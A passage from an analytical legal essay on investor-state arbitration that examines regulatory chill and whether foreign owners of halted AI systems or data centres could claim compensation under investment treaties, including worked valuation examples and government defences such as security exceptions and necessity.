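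None of these cases can reopen the field. But if ExxonMobil wins, other governments will learn that an owner can challenge both the closure of a dangerous operation and having to pay for the damage it caused. Finance ministries may worry more about the second challenge, because the damage can cost more than the lost profits.

### The case for making governments pay

Defenders of investor protection can accept much of this evidence and still deny that it shows a problem. They can argue that some of what critics call chill is a government weighing a cost it would otherwise have ignored. A government that can close a plant without compensating the owner may do so even when the owner's loss is larger than the benefit. If it has to pay, it must consider whether the closure is worth the money.

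Suppose closing a plant would prevent harm worth 1 billion euros but cost the owner 2 billion. The closure would leave the country and the owner together worse off, and a duty to pay the owner 2 billion would rightly discourage it. If the harm were worth 3 billion, the government could pay the owner in full and the closure would still be worthwhile. This argument for compensation is especially strong for foreign owners, because ministers can most easily ignore their losses.

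Denmark's climate minister once said that ending fossil fuel production fast enough for climate neutrality before 2050 would mean "incredibly expensive" compensation for foreign companies. Mehranvar cites this as an admission of regulatory chill. A defender of the treaties would say that the minister was correctly counting the cost of the policy. The remark alone doesn't show who is right, because that depends on whether the expected payments matched the companies' real losses and whether Denmark should have had to bear those losses.

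There are several reasons to doubt that the duty to pay works as well in practice:

- The government pays in cash, but the benefit of a closure is mostly an accident that doesn't happen, which brings in no revenue. A minister who cares more about this year's budget than about a rare disaster will close too little.
- The sum is uncertain. Vattenfall claimed more than three times what Germany eventually paid, and a cautious government may let the larger figure decide. Janeba (2019), in *Regulatory chill and the effect of investor state dispute settlements*, examines chill as an economic problem in which vague treaty wording plays a part.
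- The bill often arrives too late or at the wrong address. Germany closed the reactors in 2011 and paid in 2021, under a different coalition. At Moorburg, the city set the conditions and the federal government faced the claim.
- Owners who expect compensation have less reason to avoid investments that a government is likely to ban. If AET really bought into a coal plant without examining German law, a guarantee of full payment would reward it for that.

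The argument also works only if the public ought to cover the owner's loss. That is a reasonable assumption for Vattenfall's 2002 electricity quantities, which the state had granted. It is much less reasonable at Groningen, where the lost profits came from an activity that was damaging other people's houses. It is not obvious that a company ever had a right to the money it loses when it has to stop causing harm.

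A duty to pay can also make a closure easier. Germany's coal law let operators bid for payments in return for shutting down. Vattenfall had gone to arbitration to protect its Moorburg plant, but it won a payment in the first auction and the plant closed in 2021, after only about six years of regular operation. A permit dispute probably would not have closed it so soon. But the government had designed this payment and budgeted for it in advance. The treaty offers only the prospect of an unknown bill years later, which is a poor way to get the same benefit.

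The argument that compensation improves decisions is therefore right about some losses, but it is a weak defence of the present system of investor claims. The German constitutional court came closer to what the argument recommends, because it let the closure stand and required the state to remedy only particular losses.

### When chill is likelier

Whether officials can negotiate the measure case by case seems to matter most. They can easily relax a permit for a single plant in private, and each concession looks small. A general law with fixed dates is harder to bargain over because every other company will want the same exception. This fits both of Vattenfall's cases and Groningen, where the state had to agree much of the phase-out with two companies it needed for the repairs.

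New Zealand's experience with plain tobacco packaging shows that investors' claims can delay general laws too. Its government could put the law off with little political risk because a challenge to Australia's law was about to test the same legal question. Delay is much less attractive after an accident, when voters want action and would blame ministers who had waited if a second accident happened.

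The size of a claim matters relative to what the state can afford. In *Tethyan Copper v. Pakistan* (2019), a tribunal awarded about 6 billion dollars over a mine that had never operated, roughly as much as the International Monetary Fund had agreed to lend Pakistan that month. Germany could pay an award of that size, but a poorer country might not be able to, so it may give in to a claim it would probably have won.

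Greater administrative capacity can make a government either more or less likely to abandon a measure for fear of an investor's claim. Investors filed 1,325 claims worldwide between 1987 and 2023, according to Banque de France, the French central bank. Governments made far more rules than that in those years, so a small ministry may never think of the risk and will regulate without fear until the first claim arrives. A ministry with specialist lawyers, like those in Ontario, will notice the risk early and may drop a proposal that a less careful government would have passed. But good lawyers can also recognise a weak threat and redesign a measure so that it is easier to defend. Capable governments are therefore probably more likely to drop proposals before making them public, while weaker ones are more likely to back down once a company has threatened to sue.

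## Could the owner of a halted AI system bring a similar claim?

The owner could bring a similar claim if it has an investment in the country that ordered the halt and a treaty between that country and its own allows arbitration. Many AI companies would fail one of these tests because they serve foreign users from servers elsewhere, or come from a country that has no such treaty with the government they would want to sue. The foreign owner of a data centre is much better placed, and its position can be fairly close to Vattenfall's. Nobody appears to have filed a treaty claim over a halted AI system yet.

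### Four kinds of halt

The simplest way to halt a foreign AI system is to block a service that runs abroad. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy and reopened it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. The companies had told the Garante that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both lifted the blocks within about three weeks.

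A government can also order a model off the market, however customers reach it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer would then have trouble finding anyone to sue. The EU is not a party to its members' bilateral investment treaties, so the developer would have to bring its claim against a member state that carried out the order. But in *Electrabel v. Hungary* (2012), a tribunal held that Hungary was not liable for doing what a binding Commission decision required.

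Shutting a foreign-owned data centre would come closest to what Germany did to Vattenfall. Governments have mostly stopped data centres before they were built. Ireland's energy regulator imposed a moratorium on new grid connections around Dublin in 2021 and lifted it, with strict conditions, in December 2025. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 American projects, worth 156 billion dollars, in 2025, according to a count cited in *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Governments less often close existing technology businesses, but in June 2025 Canada ordered the Chinese camera maker Hikvision to cease all operations there on national security grounds. Hikvision went to the Canadian courts and threatened a treaty claim, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*.

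Finally, a government can leave a system running but exclude its supplier from certain customers or networks. Sweden excluded Huawei from its 5G networks, and Huawei has brought a treaty claim in response. In February 2026 President Trump told American agencies to stop using the AI of Anthropic, which the Pentagon had called a supply risk. Anthropic went to court in the United States because, as an American company, it had no treaty to rely on, just as E.ON had none against Germany.

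### Does an AI company have an investment?

Most treaties define an investment broadly. Germany's model treaty of 2008 covers "every kind of asset", and other treaties list company shares, loans, contracts, licences and intellectual property as examples. A few, such as the one between Canada and Peru, have closed lists. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026) points out that these are harder for technology companies to fit into. If the claim goes to ICSID, tribunals usually also ask whether the investor committed money or other assets, for a fairly long time, at some risk, and in a way that contributed to the host country's economy.

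A data centre passes these tests easily. The owner has paid for land, buildings, cooling and chips, and usually holds permits and an electricity contract. Quinn Emanuel notes that banks and bondholders may also have protected investments, depending on how the treaty treats debt. Much of the money for new data centres is borrowed, so closing one could lead to claims from lenders in several countries, even if the owner's country has no treaty.

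A model is harder to classify. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law* (McLaughlin, 2023) divides an AI system into algorithms, data and sometimes hardware, and considers each separately. Hardware is ordinary property. Algorithms and source code are protected if the law of the country concerned treats them as intellectual property. In the EU, copyright protects original computer programs, but the European Patent Office regards algorithms as mathematical, which makes them difficult to patent. Trade secret protection varies a lot between countries.

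The most valuable part of a modern model is its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Copyright protection for them is doubtful because no person wrote them, so a company would probably have to rely on trade secrecy. That makes the claim harder, because a halt does not reveal the secret. The company keeps the weights and can still use them in every other country. It loses only the chance to sell in one market, which is less obviously property.

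The status of user data is also unsettled. According to Lightfoot and colleagues, no published award has decided whether data can be an investment. European privacy law gives rights over personal data to the people the data describes, not to the company that collected it. The pending case *Einarsson v. Canada* may help to settle whether data qualifies as an investment. In that case, shareholders of a company that had mapped the seabed claim that Canada disclosed the company's seismic data without paying for it.

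Companies may not need to win these arguments separately. Since the 1970s, tribunals have tended to look at a business as a whole instead of testing each contract and asset by itself. If a foreign company runs a model in its own local data centre, under a local licence and for local customers, a tribunal would probably treat these as one investment. Whether the model itself counts as an investment matters most when the company has nothing else in the country.

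### Is the investment in the country?

Investment treaties normally protect only investments in the territory of the state that took the measure. Selling to people there from abroad is trade, which comes under different agreements that do not let companies sue the state.

Suppose an American company runs a chatbot from servers in Virginia, people in another country subscribe over the internet, and that country blocks the chatbot. The closest precedent is probably *Apotex v. United States*. Apotex made generic medicines in Canada and had done extensive work there to satisfy American regulators, but the tribunal held that it was an exporter and had no investment in the United States. In *Bayview v. Mexico*, another tribunal held that the North American Free Trade Agreement did not protect investors whose investments were wholly in their own country, even if a neighbour's actions harmed them.

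Other tribunals have been more flexible. In *SGS v. Philippines*, an inspection company's local liaison office was enough of a link, even though the company did most of its work abroad. In *European Media Ventures v. Czech Republic*, a contract counted because it concerned a licence to broadcast in the country. Lightfoot and colleagues conclude from such cases that local users or local revenue might be enough, and that any substantial economic impact in the country probably would be.

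That conclusion is too generous to the companies. Every successful exporter has local customers and revenue, so if these were enough, the distinction between trade and investment would disappear. In the cases where tribunals were more flexible, the investor also had an office or a contract in the country. A company that serves a model entirely from abroad therefore has a weak claim. The claim is weaker still if the company has told the regulator that it does not operate in the country, as DeepSeek's owners told the Garante.

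A local sales subsidiary meets this requirement, because shares in a local company are a standard example of an investment. But the subsidiary may have only a few dozen employees, while the parent earns most of the profit abroad. Tribunals have disagreed about whether the parent can recover that profit too, including in two cases about American companies that sold corn syrup in Mexico. In *Archer Daniels Midland v. Mexico* (2007), the tribunal refused to compensate for syrup that the company would have made in the United States and exported. In *Cargill v. Mexico* (2009), the tribunal did compensate the parent for syrup it could no longer supply to its Mexican subsidiary. An AI company with a sales office in one country and its computers in another would need a tribunal to follow *Cargill* in order to recover the profit it earns outside the country that halted its system.

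Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, argues that when a country requires an AI company to obtain a licence or install servers locally, the company may have made an investment there. China, Russia, India and others require companies to keep certain kinds of data on local servers, partly to have more control over them. This requirement can unintentionally give a foreign company the local assets it needs to bring a claim.

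### Which owners have a treaty?

Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and the United States has no investment treaty with Germany, France, Britain, Ireland, Italy or China that provides for arbitration. The Congressional Research Service (2021) still listed Britain and the EU only as possible partners for future agreements. The United States does have such treaties with nine EU members in central and eastern Europe, most of them concluded after the fall of communism. The US International Trade Administration dates those with Poland and Romania to 1994, and UNCTAD's *United States of America*, a list of the country's treaties, shows the Romanian one as still in force.

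An American company could therefore go to arbitration if Poland closed its data centre, but if Germany closed an identical one, the company could sue only in the German courts. Investment treaties are reciprocal, so a French or German AI company has no treaty claim against the United States either.

China's coverage of the EU is almost the reverse. Gáspár-Szilágyi, in *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*, examined all 25 of China's treaties with EU members. The newer ones, with Germany, France, the Netherlands and others, let investors bring any dispute over an existing investment to arbitration. China was suspicious of foreign arbitrators in the 1980s and early 1990s, so some of its treaties from that period have no arbitration clause for investors, and others allow arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation.

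| Owner's home country | Country that orders the halt | Can the owner go to arbitration under a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Germany, France, Britain, Italy, Ireland | No |
| United States | China | No |
| United States | Poland, Romania | Yes |
| United States | South Korea | Yes, under a trade agreement |
| China | Germany, France, Netherlands, Sweden | Yes |
| China | Poland, Britain | Only over the amount of compensation for expropriation |
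| China | Romania | Only if Romania agrees to it in the particular case |
| China | Italy, Denmark, Austria, Bulgaria | No, although a treaty exists |
| China | Ireland | No treaty |
| An EU member | Another EU member | Not reliably, since EU courts reject such claims |

Tribunals disagree about how to read the limited clauses. Some have held that arbitrators who may decide the amount of compensation may also decide whether an expropriation took place, since otherwise a state could avoid arbitration by denying it. Others have read the clauses literally. An investor might also try to borrow a better clause from another treaty. Most treaties promise to treat an investor at least as well as investors from any other country, and in *Maffezini v. Spain* (2000) a tribunal held that this promise can include access to arbitration. Gáspár-Szilágyi thinks it very unlikely, though not impossible, that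 a tribunal would allow this where the original treaty has no arbitration clause.

China's treaties with EU members, except the one with Finland, also do not protect investors who have not yet entered the host country. A Chinese company would usually have no claim if a government refused it permission to build a data centre, but it might have a claim if the government ordered it to close an existing one.

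These gaps apply to many of the halts so far. DeepSeek's owners could not have taken Italy to arbitration, because the treaty between China and Italy gives investors no right to it. OpenAI had no treaty to use against Italy in 2023, and xAI has none to use against Indonesia or Malaysia. The gaps also affect some of the largest American projects abroad. Quinn Emanuel mentions $15.2 billion that Microsoft is investing in the United Arab Emirates, $15 billion that Google has committed to a data centre hub in India, and a 500-megawatt site that xAI has announced in Saudi Arabia. None of these countries has an investment treaty with the United States that provides for arbitration.

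Even where the United States has an agreement, arbitration may be limited. *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2022) explains that the country's 2020 agreement with Mexico and Canada reduced investors' access to arbitration. American and Canadian investors can no longer use arbitration against each other's governments. The United States is also an unpromising country to sue because, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had never lost a case of this kind as of January 2021.

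A company not covered by a treaty might find consent to arbitration in the host country's own law. According to UNCTAD's *Investor–State arbitration under investment laws* (2025), about 17 per cent of the 132 national investment laws in force give advance consent to arbitration, much as the ECT does. About nine in ten cases under such laws have been against developing economies. A company building a large data centre can also negotiate an arbitration clause in its contract with the government, as Shell and ExxonMobil did at Groningen.

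### Routing ownership through a third country

Companies can often fill a gap in treaty coverage by changing who owns the asset on paper. For example, an American company that wants protection in Britain could own its British data centre through a company in Singapore, which has an investment treaty with Britain. IISD's *The United Kingdom faces its First ISDS Arbitration* (2026) reports that a Singapore-based company and its British subsidiary took Britain to ICSID under that treaty in August 2025 over a blocked coal mine in Cumbria.

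Tribunals generally accept this kind of planning if the company does it early enough. ExxonMobil moved its Venezuelan oil projects under a Dutch holding company in 2005 and 2006, partly to gain treaty protection. In *Mobil v. Venezuela* (2010), the tribunal let it claim over the nationalisation that followed, but not over royalties and taxes that were already in dispute when it restructured.

Philip Morris restructured too late for its claim against Australia to succeed. The government announced plain packaging for cigarettes in April 2010, and the group transferred its Australian business to a company in Hong Kong in February 2011. The tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 as an abuse of rights, because a dispute over that particular measure was already foreseeable when the transfer took place. For an AI company, general talk about the dangers of AI would probably not make a dispute foreseeable.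 A published bill to let ministers close data centres might, and an investigation of the company's own system almost certainly would.

The holding company may also need to do substantial business where it is registered. Many treaties let a state deny protection to a company that doesn't, if investors from a third country own it. Quinn Emanuel advises investors to deal with this before they invest and to record the commercial reasons for the structure.

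An American AI company can no longer rely on an EU subsidiary to bring such a claim against an EU country. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European users through Irish companies, and many other American businesses own their European subsidiaries through Ireland or the Netherlands. A claim by an Irish or Dutch company against Germany would be an intra-EU claim, and EU courts would refuse to enforce any resulting award. To get reliable protection against a German closure, the American owner would need a holding company outside the EU, in a country whose treaty with Germany allows arbitration.

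### A closed data centre and a suspended model

The size of a claim depends heavily on what the government halts and for how long. As an example with invented figures, suppose an American company owns a data centre in Poland through a Polish subsidiary. It spent 400 million euros on land, buildings and a grid connection, which should last 20 years, and 600 million on AI chips, which it expects to use for five. After two years, Poland orders the site to close permanently because it considers the systems running there dangerous.

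The American treaty with Poland covers the owner, and the investment is plainly in Poland. The company's expropriation claim differs importantly from Vattenfall's because chips can be moved to another country, while a reactor can't be moved or put to another use. If the company recovers 240 million euros by selling the chips and 80 million by selling the property, Poland could argue that it has not lost most of its investment. A tribunal would probably still treat the closure as equivalent to a taking, because the Polish business has ended completely, and would deduct the 320 million from the compensation. Poland's stronger defence would be the police powers doctrine, which could reduce the compensation to nothing if the closure was a proportionate response to a real danger.

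If Poland lost, the tribunal would have to value the data centre as it stood just before the order. A common method is to estimate the cash it would have earned and discount those earnings to their value at that date. Suppose the existing chips would have earned 250 million euros after running costs in the first year, 200 million in the second and 150 million in the third, falling as newer chips attracted the better-paying customers. The buildings and grid connection would still have been worth 300 million euros at the end of the third year. At a discount rate of 12 per cent a year, the calculation is as follows.

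| | Million euros |
|---|---|
| Three years' earnings from the existing chips | 489 |
| Buildings and grid connection after three years | 214 |
| Value before the order | 703 |
| Less resale of chips and property | −320 |
| Loss | 383 |

The company would ask for more, arguing that it planned to replace the chips every few years and run the site for another 18 years. If each later generation of chips left a surplus of 90 million euros a year after paying for itself, the value before the order would rise to 926 million and the loss to 606 million. The extra 223 million comes mostly from chips that the company has not bought. It still has the money it would have spent on them and can build elsewhere, so a tribunal should be sceptical of most of this amount. But a site with a large grid connection is hard to replace, and the company could fairly ask for some compensation for that.

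Tribunals are often cautious about forecasts for young businesses. In *Bear Creek v. Peru* (2017), Peru had revoked a Canadian company's right to develop a silver mine after local protests. The tribunal found an indirect expropriation. The company had claimed more than 500 million dollars, but the tribunal awarded only the roughly 18 million the company had spent, because the mine had never operated. The invented data centre has operated for two years, which is better than no record but short for an 18-year forecast.

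The valuation date would matter even more than it did for Vattenfall's reactors. If the chips lose value evenly over five years, they lose 10 million euros a month. Suppose Poland had announced an investigation six months before the order, and buyers had immediately lost interest in the site. The valuation date normally comes before such news, so the tribunal would value the chips at 60 million euros more than on the date of the order. It would then have to deduct what they earned in those six months, or the company would be paid twice. The chips would be almost worthless by the end of a nine-year arbitration, but that would not reduce the compensation, which depends on their value at the earlier date, with interest.

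According to UNCTAD, investors who win treaty cases receive on average about 35 per cent of what they claimed. At that average, a successful claim of 606 million euros would bring about 212 million. A company that loses gets nothing.

Suppose Poland leaves the data centre alone but suspends one of the company's models for 60 days while it investigates a safety problem. The model earns 120 million euros a year after running costs, and the company expects to replace it in a year. The company loses about 20 million during the suspension. If a tenth of the customers never return, it loses another 10 million over the remaining ten months. The total of 30 million is about 4 per cent of the business's value.

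This is very unlikely to be an expropriation. Lightfoot and colleagues note that a measure must be more than "merely ephemeral" to qualify, and doubt that a week-long block of social media in Sri Lanka would. The company could still complain of unfair treatment if the regulator had given no reasons, or had ignored the same fault in a Polish competitor's model. But 35 per cent of 30 million euros is about 10 million, and UNCTAD estimates that the state's costs alone average 5.7 million dollars per case. The company's own costs could use up most of what it won.

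The company's best reply is that AI models age quickly. If the model would have been on sale for only a year, 60 days is a sixth of its commercial life, and a ten-month suspension would destroy nearly all of its value even if the government called it temporary. This argument is economically sound, but it succeeds in law only if the tribunal treats the model as a separate investment, which the tribunal in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* refused to do with individual cigarette products. A tribunal would probably treat an AI company that replaces its models every year the same way.

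Long suspensions are riskier for governments, particularly if nobody is working to end them. In *Windstream v. Canada* (2016), Ontario had put offshore wind farms on hold, saying the science was uncertain, although Windstream already had a contract to supply power from one. The tribunal did not object to the caution itself, but it found that the government had done relatively little to resolve the uncertainty and had left the company in legal limbo. It awarded 25.2 million Canadian dollars. A government that suspends a model until its risks are better understood would therefore be wise to pay for the research, set dates for reviewing the suspension and tell the company what would end it.

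### Could a tribunal order the system switched back on?

Compensation paid years later is of limited use to a company whose product may be obsolete by then, so the company might ask the tribunal to suspend the halt while the case continues. Article 47 of the ICSID Convention lets a tribunal "recommend" provisional measures to protect either side's rights, and tribunals have generally treated them as binding. The company would have to show that its claim was at least plausible, that the matter was urgent, that money could not repair the harm, and that the order would not burden the state disproportionately.

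The requirement about money is the hardest to meet, because money can repair lost sales. In *Occidental v. Ecuador* (2007), an American oil company asked a tribunal to order Ecuador to return an oilfield it had taken over. The tribunal refused, since damages would be an adequate remedy if the company won. Some tribunals have been more willing to intervene. In *Perenco v. Ecuador* (2009), the tribunal told Ecuador to stop collecting a disputed oil levy while the case was pending. But the government there stood to lose only money. If a government said that an AI system was dangerous, arbitrators would have to take responsibility for switching it back on, and it is hard to imagine many doing so.

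American treaties since the 1990s commonly bar a tribunal from suspending the measure the investor is challenging, and CETA contains a similar rule.

Timing is another obstacle. Vattenfall's tribunal took seven months to form, and a 60-day suspension would end long before that. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce, whose rules some treaties allow investors to choose, can appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day and aims for a decision five days later. In 2015 one of these arbitrators temporarily barred Ukraine from charging the British gas company JKX a higher royalty. An AI company could also request an emergency arbitrator, but it would still have to explain why money would not be adequate compensation.

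A tribunal might be more willing to prevent irreversible damage. If a government ordered a company to delete a model's weights or hand its source code to a local competitor, compensation would be hard to calculate and the secret could not be recovered. An order to keep a sealed copy of the weights would protect the company without putting the system back into use.

### What lawyers expect

Most recent legal writing predicts more claims. Lightfoot and colleagues expect technology cases to increase as governments regulate AI and data more closely. Eftekhar thinks AI disputes are "very likely, if not already" under way, and expects investment arbitration to shift gradually from oil, mining and construction towards technology. White & Case describes AI disputes as still to come and suggests which treaty protections companies might use.

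Several of these writers have a commercial interest in the prediction. Lightfoot and Nascimbene work for the law firm Cooley, which co-published their paper with a research institute. White & Case and Quinn Emanuel represent clients in such cases, and the PDF of Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* is labelled "Attorney Advertising". Their accounts of the law can still be accurate, but they have good reason to stress the risk. Quinn Emanuel, for example, cites Vattenfall's settlement as proof that the threat of arbitration can push a state to pay, without mentioning that Germany's constitutional court had already required a remedy.

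Academics are more cautious. McLaughlin argues that the treaties are an unpredictable way of settling disputes over AI, and wants states to rewrite them. Gáspár-Szilágyi doubts that EU governments will face a wave of Chinese claims, because Chinese investment in the EU and Britain fell from 47.4 billion euros in 2016 to 10.6 billion in 2021, and Chinese companies have seldom used arbitration. He expects much to depend on whether Huawei wins its claim against Sweden.

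Lightfoot and colleagues found few treaty cases by technology companies, and most did not concern new regulation. IBM's claim against Ecuador, for instance, was about unpaid bills and settled for $3.5 million. They also point out that technology companies usually prefer to settle, and that suing the government of an important market is unattractive. An AI company that hopes to return to a country in a few weeks has less reason to sue than Vattenfall, which had no prospect of restarting its reactors.

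Investors have threatened such claims more often than they have filed them. Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, has given notice of a dispute with the Netherlands, which intervened in the company in September 2025, and the claim could reach 8 billion dollars. American investors in the online retailer Coupang have threatened a claim against South Korea over the government's response to a data breach. The closest precedent for a halted AI service may be Uber's dispute with Colombia. In December 2019 Uber gave notice of a treaty claim after an order against its ride-hailing service. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Uber never filed the claim.

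## How could a government defend its halt of a foreign AI system or limit the claim in advance?

A government facing a treaty claim over a halted AI system could rely on a security exception in the treaty, plead necessity under general international law, or argue that it was using its ordinary power to protect the public. Tribunals have disagreed about the first two defences even when judging the same events. A government that wants to know how much it would owe therefore has to prepare before the halt, through its licences, compensation rules and treaties.

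### Security exceptions

A security exception is a treaty clause that exempts measures a state takes to protect its essential security interests. If the exception applies, the state has not broken the treaty and owes nothing under it. The clause's wording determines how much a tribunal may review.

| Wording | Example | What a tribunal can review |
|---|---|---|
| No exception | China–Sweden | The whole measure |
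| Action "directed to" protecting essential security | India–Mauritius | Whether the measure really concerned essential security |
| Measures "necessary" for essential security | India–Germany, United States–Argentina | Also whether the state needed the measure |
| Measures the state "considers necessary" | United States model treaty of 2012 | Probably only good faith |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept the state's plea | United States–South Korea, United States–Colombia | Nothing, once the state invokes the exception |

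Lawyers call the last two kinds self-judging, because the state decides for itself whether the measure is necessary. In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), American investors complained that Colombia had seized their property development near Medellín over suspected links to drug trafficking. Colombia invoked the exception, and the tribunal dismissed the claims.

The United States' agreement with South Korea contains the same instruction, so if South Korea closed an American-owned data centre and invoked security, the tribunal would have to accept that defence.

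The security exception in Article 24 of the ECT is also self-judging, but it does not apply to expropriation. Germany could not have used it against the expropriation part of Vattenfall's claim, even if the arbitrators had considered a reactor accident a security matter. Article 24 also has an exception for protecting human life and health, but it does not apply to any of the treaty's promises to investors.

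### One satellite contract, two results

Two cases against India show how much treaty wording and evidence can matter. In January 2005 Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed to lease most of the capacity of two satellites to the company Devas. On 17 February 2011 the cabinet's security committee decided that the S-band radio frequencies involved were no longer available for commercial use, and Antrix cancelled the contract. Shareholders from Mauritius and the German company Deutsche Telekom brought separate claims under different treaties. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) in The Hague administered both.

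The Mauritian treaty covered action "directed to" protecting essential security. In the first decision, PCA's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016), the arbitrators held that India did not have to prove that cancelling the contract was necessary. They gave India a "wide measure of deference" and wrote that an investor challenging a security decision has a heavy burden, such as proving bad faith. But the majority accepted the defence for only 60 per cent of the investment and ordered India to compensate the shareholders for the other 40, according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018). One arbitrator, David Haigh, dissented. He thought India's only settled aim had been to end the contract as cheaply as possible.

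In its interim award of December 2017, the second tribunal rejected the defence completely. The security exception in the German treaty covered measures only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The arbitrators asked whether India had aimed the measure principally at security, whether security objectively required it, and whether India had reasonable alternatives. According to IISD, India did not have to show that there was an emergency or that it had no other option.

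India's own files did most of the damage:

- Officials had listed military needs alongside train-tracking, disaster warnings and distance learning. They also worried that Devas had paid too little and that the press suspected a scandal.
- India said its military needs had become clear at a meeting in December 2009. The minutes show that the army agreed to look for other ways to meet its needs, and India produced no evidence of what it found.
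- In July 2010 a government lawyer advised that a cabinet decision would make it legally safer to end the contract. When officials then asked the cabinet committee to act, they mentioned only the strategic and social needs.
- The committee took the frequencies away from Devas without reserving them for the armed forces, and ministries argued about their use for almost four years.
- The senior officials involved did not testify. India's witnesses described the former head of the space agency as a "terribly busy person".

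India failed to have this award set aside, according to LALIVE's *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2025). Both tribunals rejected the security defence at least in part, as ASIL Insights (2024) notes, but the second decision is more convincing. In its 60/40 split, the first tribunal assumed that India had reserved a share of the frequencies for security, which it had not yet done. However, the second tribunal applied a stricter clause and saw passages that India may have blacked out in the first case.

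White & Case lists several dangers that governments may cite when they restrict foreign AI. For example, a company's home government could demand its users' data, or a chatbot's answers could be politically slanted. Under a clause like the German one, the risk to users' data would probably count as essential security if the system handled government or telecommunications data. Political slant is a more doubtful ground. The *Deutsche Telekom* tribunal relied on a European human rights ruling that national security could not be stretched "beyond its natural meaning" to cover drug trafficking. A credible fear that a system could help someone attack the power grid would easily qualify, but worries about jobs or copyright would not. A government with several of these motives needs records from before the halt showing that security was the main one.

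### Huawei v. Sweden

The closest pending case is Huawei's claim against Sweden. On 20 October 2020 the Swedish telecoms regulator barred bidders for 5G licences from installing new equipment from Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, in central parts of their networks, and required them to remove the two suppliers' existing equipment there by 1 January 2025. The regulator relied on concerns raised by Sweden's security service, and a Swedish appeal court upheld the ban, according to TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network*.

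Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) calls these concerns "vague and unsubstantiated" and the ban discriminatory, and points out that Huawei's main global competitor, Ericsson, is Swedish. Huawei wants 5.2 billion kronor (about 569 million dollars), according to *Sweden*, UNCTAD's list of the country's cases.

Sweden's 1982 treaty with China has no security exception, so Sweden has to defend the ban as legitimate regulation or show that Huawei had no protected investment. On the second point, it argues that the treaty does not cover Chinese investments held through a third country, and Huawei owns its Swedish company through a Dutch one. It also argues that Huawei never had a right to supply 5G equipment. In March 2023 the tribunal refused to rule on these objections separately (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 3*, 2023). An AI company excluded from contracts it only hoped to win would face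 a similar objection.

The tribunal heard the case in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set deadlines of May 2025 for the last written arguments and June 2025 for submissions on costs. UNCTAD still lists the case as pending.

*Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) gives Sweden some support. Canada had used a security review to stop an Egyptian investor from taking voting control of a mobile operator, and White & Case note that the tribunal deferred significantly to that decision. But Canada had reviewed a single transaction, while Sweden named two companies in a rule for the whole market.

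### Necessity

A state can plead necessity even if its treaty has no security exception. Necessity is a general defence in international law, and it excuses a breach that the state admits or a tribunal has found. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which most tribunals treat as the authoritative statement of the rule, sets strict conditions:

- The measure must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
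- It must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.
- The treaty must not rule out the defence.
- The state must not have contributed to the emergency.

Argentina has tested this defence more than any other country. During its economic collapse of 2001 and 2002, it ended the peso's fixed link to the dollar and stopped utilities from charging rates tied to the dollar. American investors sued under a treaty with an exception for "necessary" measures. Argentina relied on both that exception and the general defence, and the tribunals reached different conclusions.

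| Case | Did the defence succeed? | Award |
|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | No | 133 million dollars |
| *LG&E* (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months | 57 million for losses outside that period |
| *Enron* (2007) | No | 106 million, annulled in 2010 |
| *Sempra* (2007) | No | 128 million, annulled in 2010 |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | Mostly | 2.8 million |
| *El Paso* (2011) | No | 43 million |

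The tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina could have dealt with the crisis in another way and whether its own policies had helped to cause it. They also disagreed about whether the treaty exception was the same as the general defence. The committee that annulled the *Sempra* award held that they were different and that the tribunal should have applied the treaty's own test. Both Indian tribunals also treated them as separate, so a state with an exception in its treaty should rely on that first.

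A necessity defense would rarely justify a long halt of an AI system, because a government can usually choose something milder, such as disabling one function or restricting who may use the system. If the government had invited the owner into the country and left the system unregulated, the owner would argue that the government had contributed to the danger.

The requirement that a danger be "imminent" is hard to meet when the danger is a forecast. In *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997), Hungary had abandoned a dam project on the Danube for fear of environmental damage. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if its distance makes it no less certain, but found the dangers Hungary described too uncertain. A prediction that AI may become dangerous within ten years would probably fail for the same reason. If a system were attacking hospitals from a data centre,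 cutting its power would be much easier to justify, at least until engineers had contained it.

### When experts disagree about the danger

The police powers doctrine, Germany's main defence against Vattenfall, suits most safety halts better than the necessity defence because it does not require an emergency. The government still has to explain why it acted before any serious harm occurred, and the company will easily find experts who think the danger is exaggerated.

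Tribunals usually look at how the government reached its decision and avoid judging the science themselves. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), an American manufacturer complained that Canada had ended farm use of the pesticide lindane after a biased review. The tribunal declined to decide whether lindane was dangerous. It found that the regulator had acted within its mandate out of growing concern about the chemical, and dismissed the claim.

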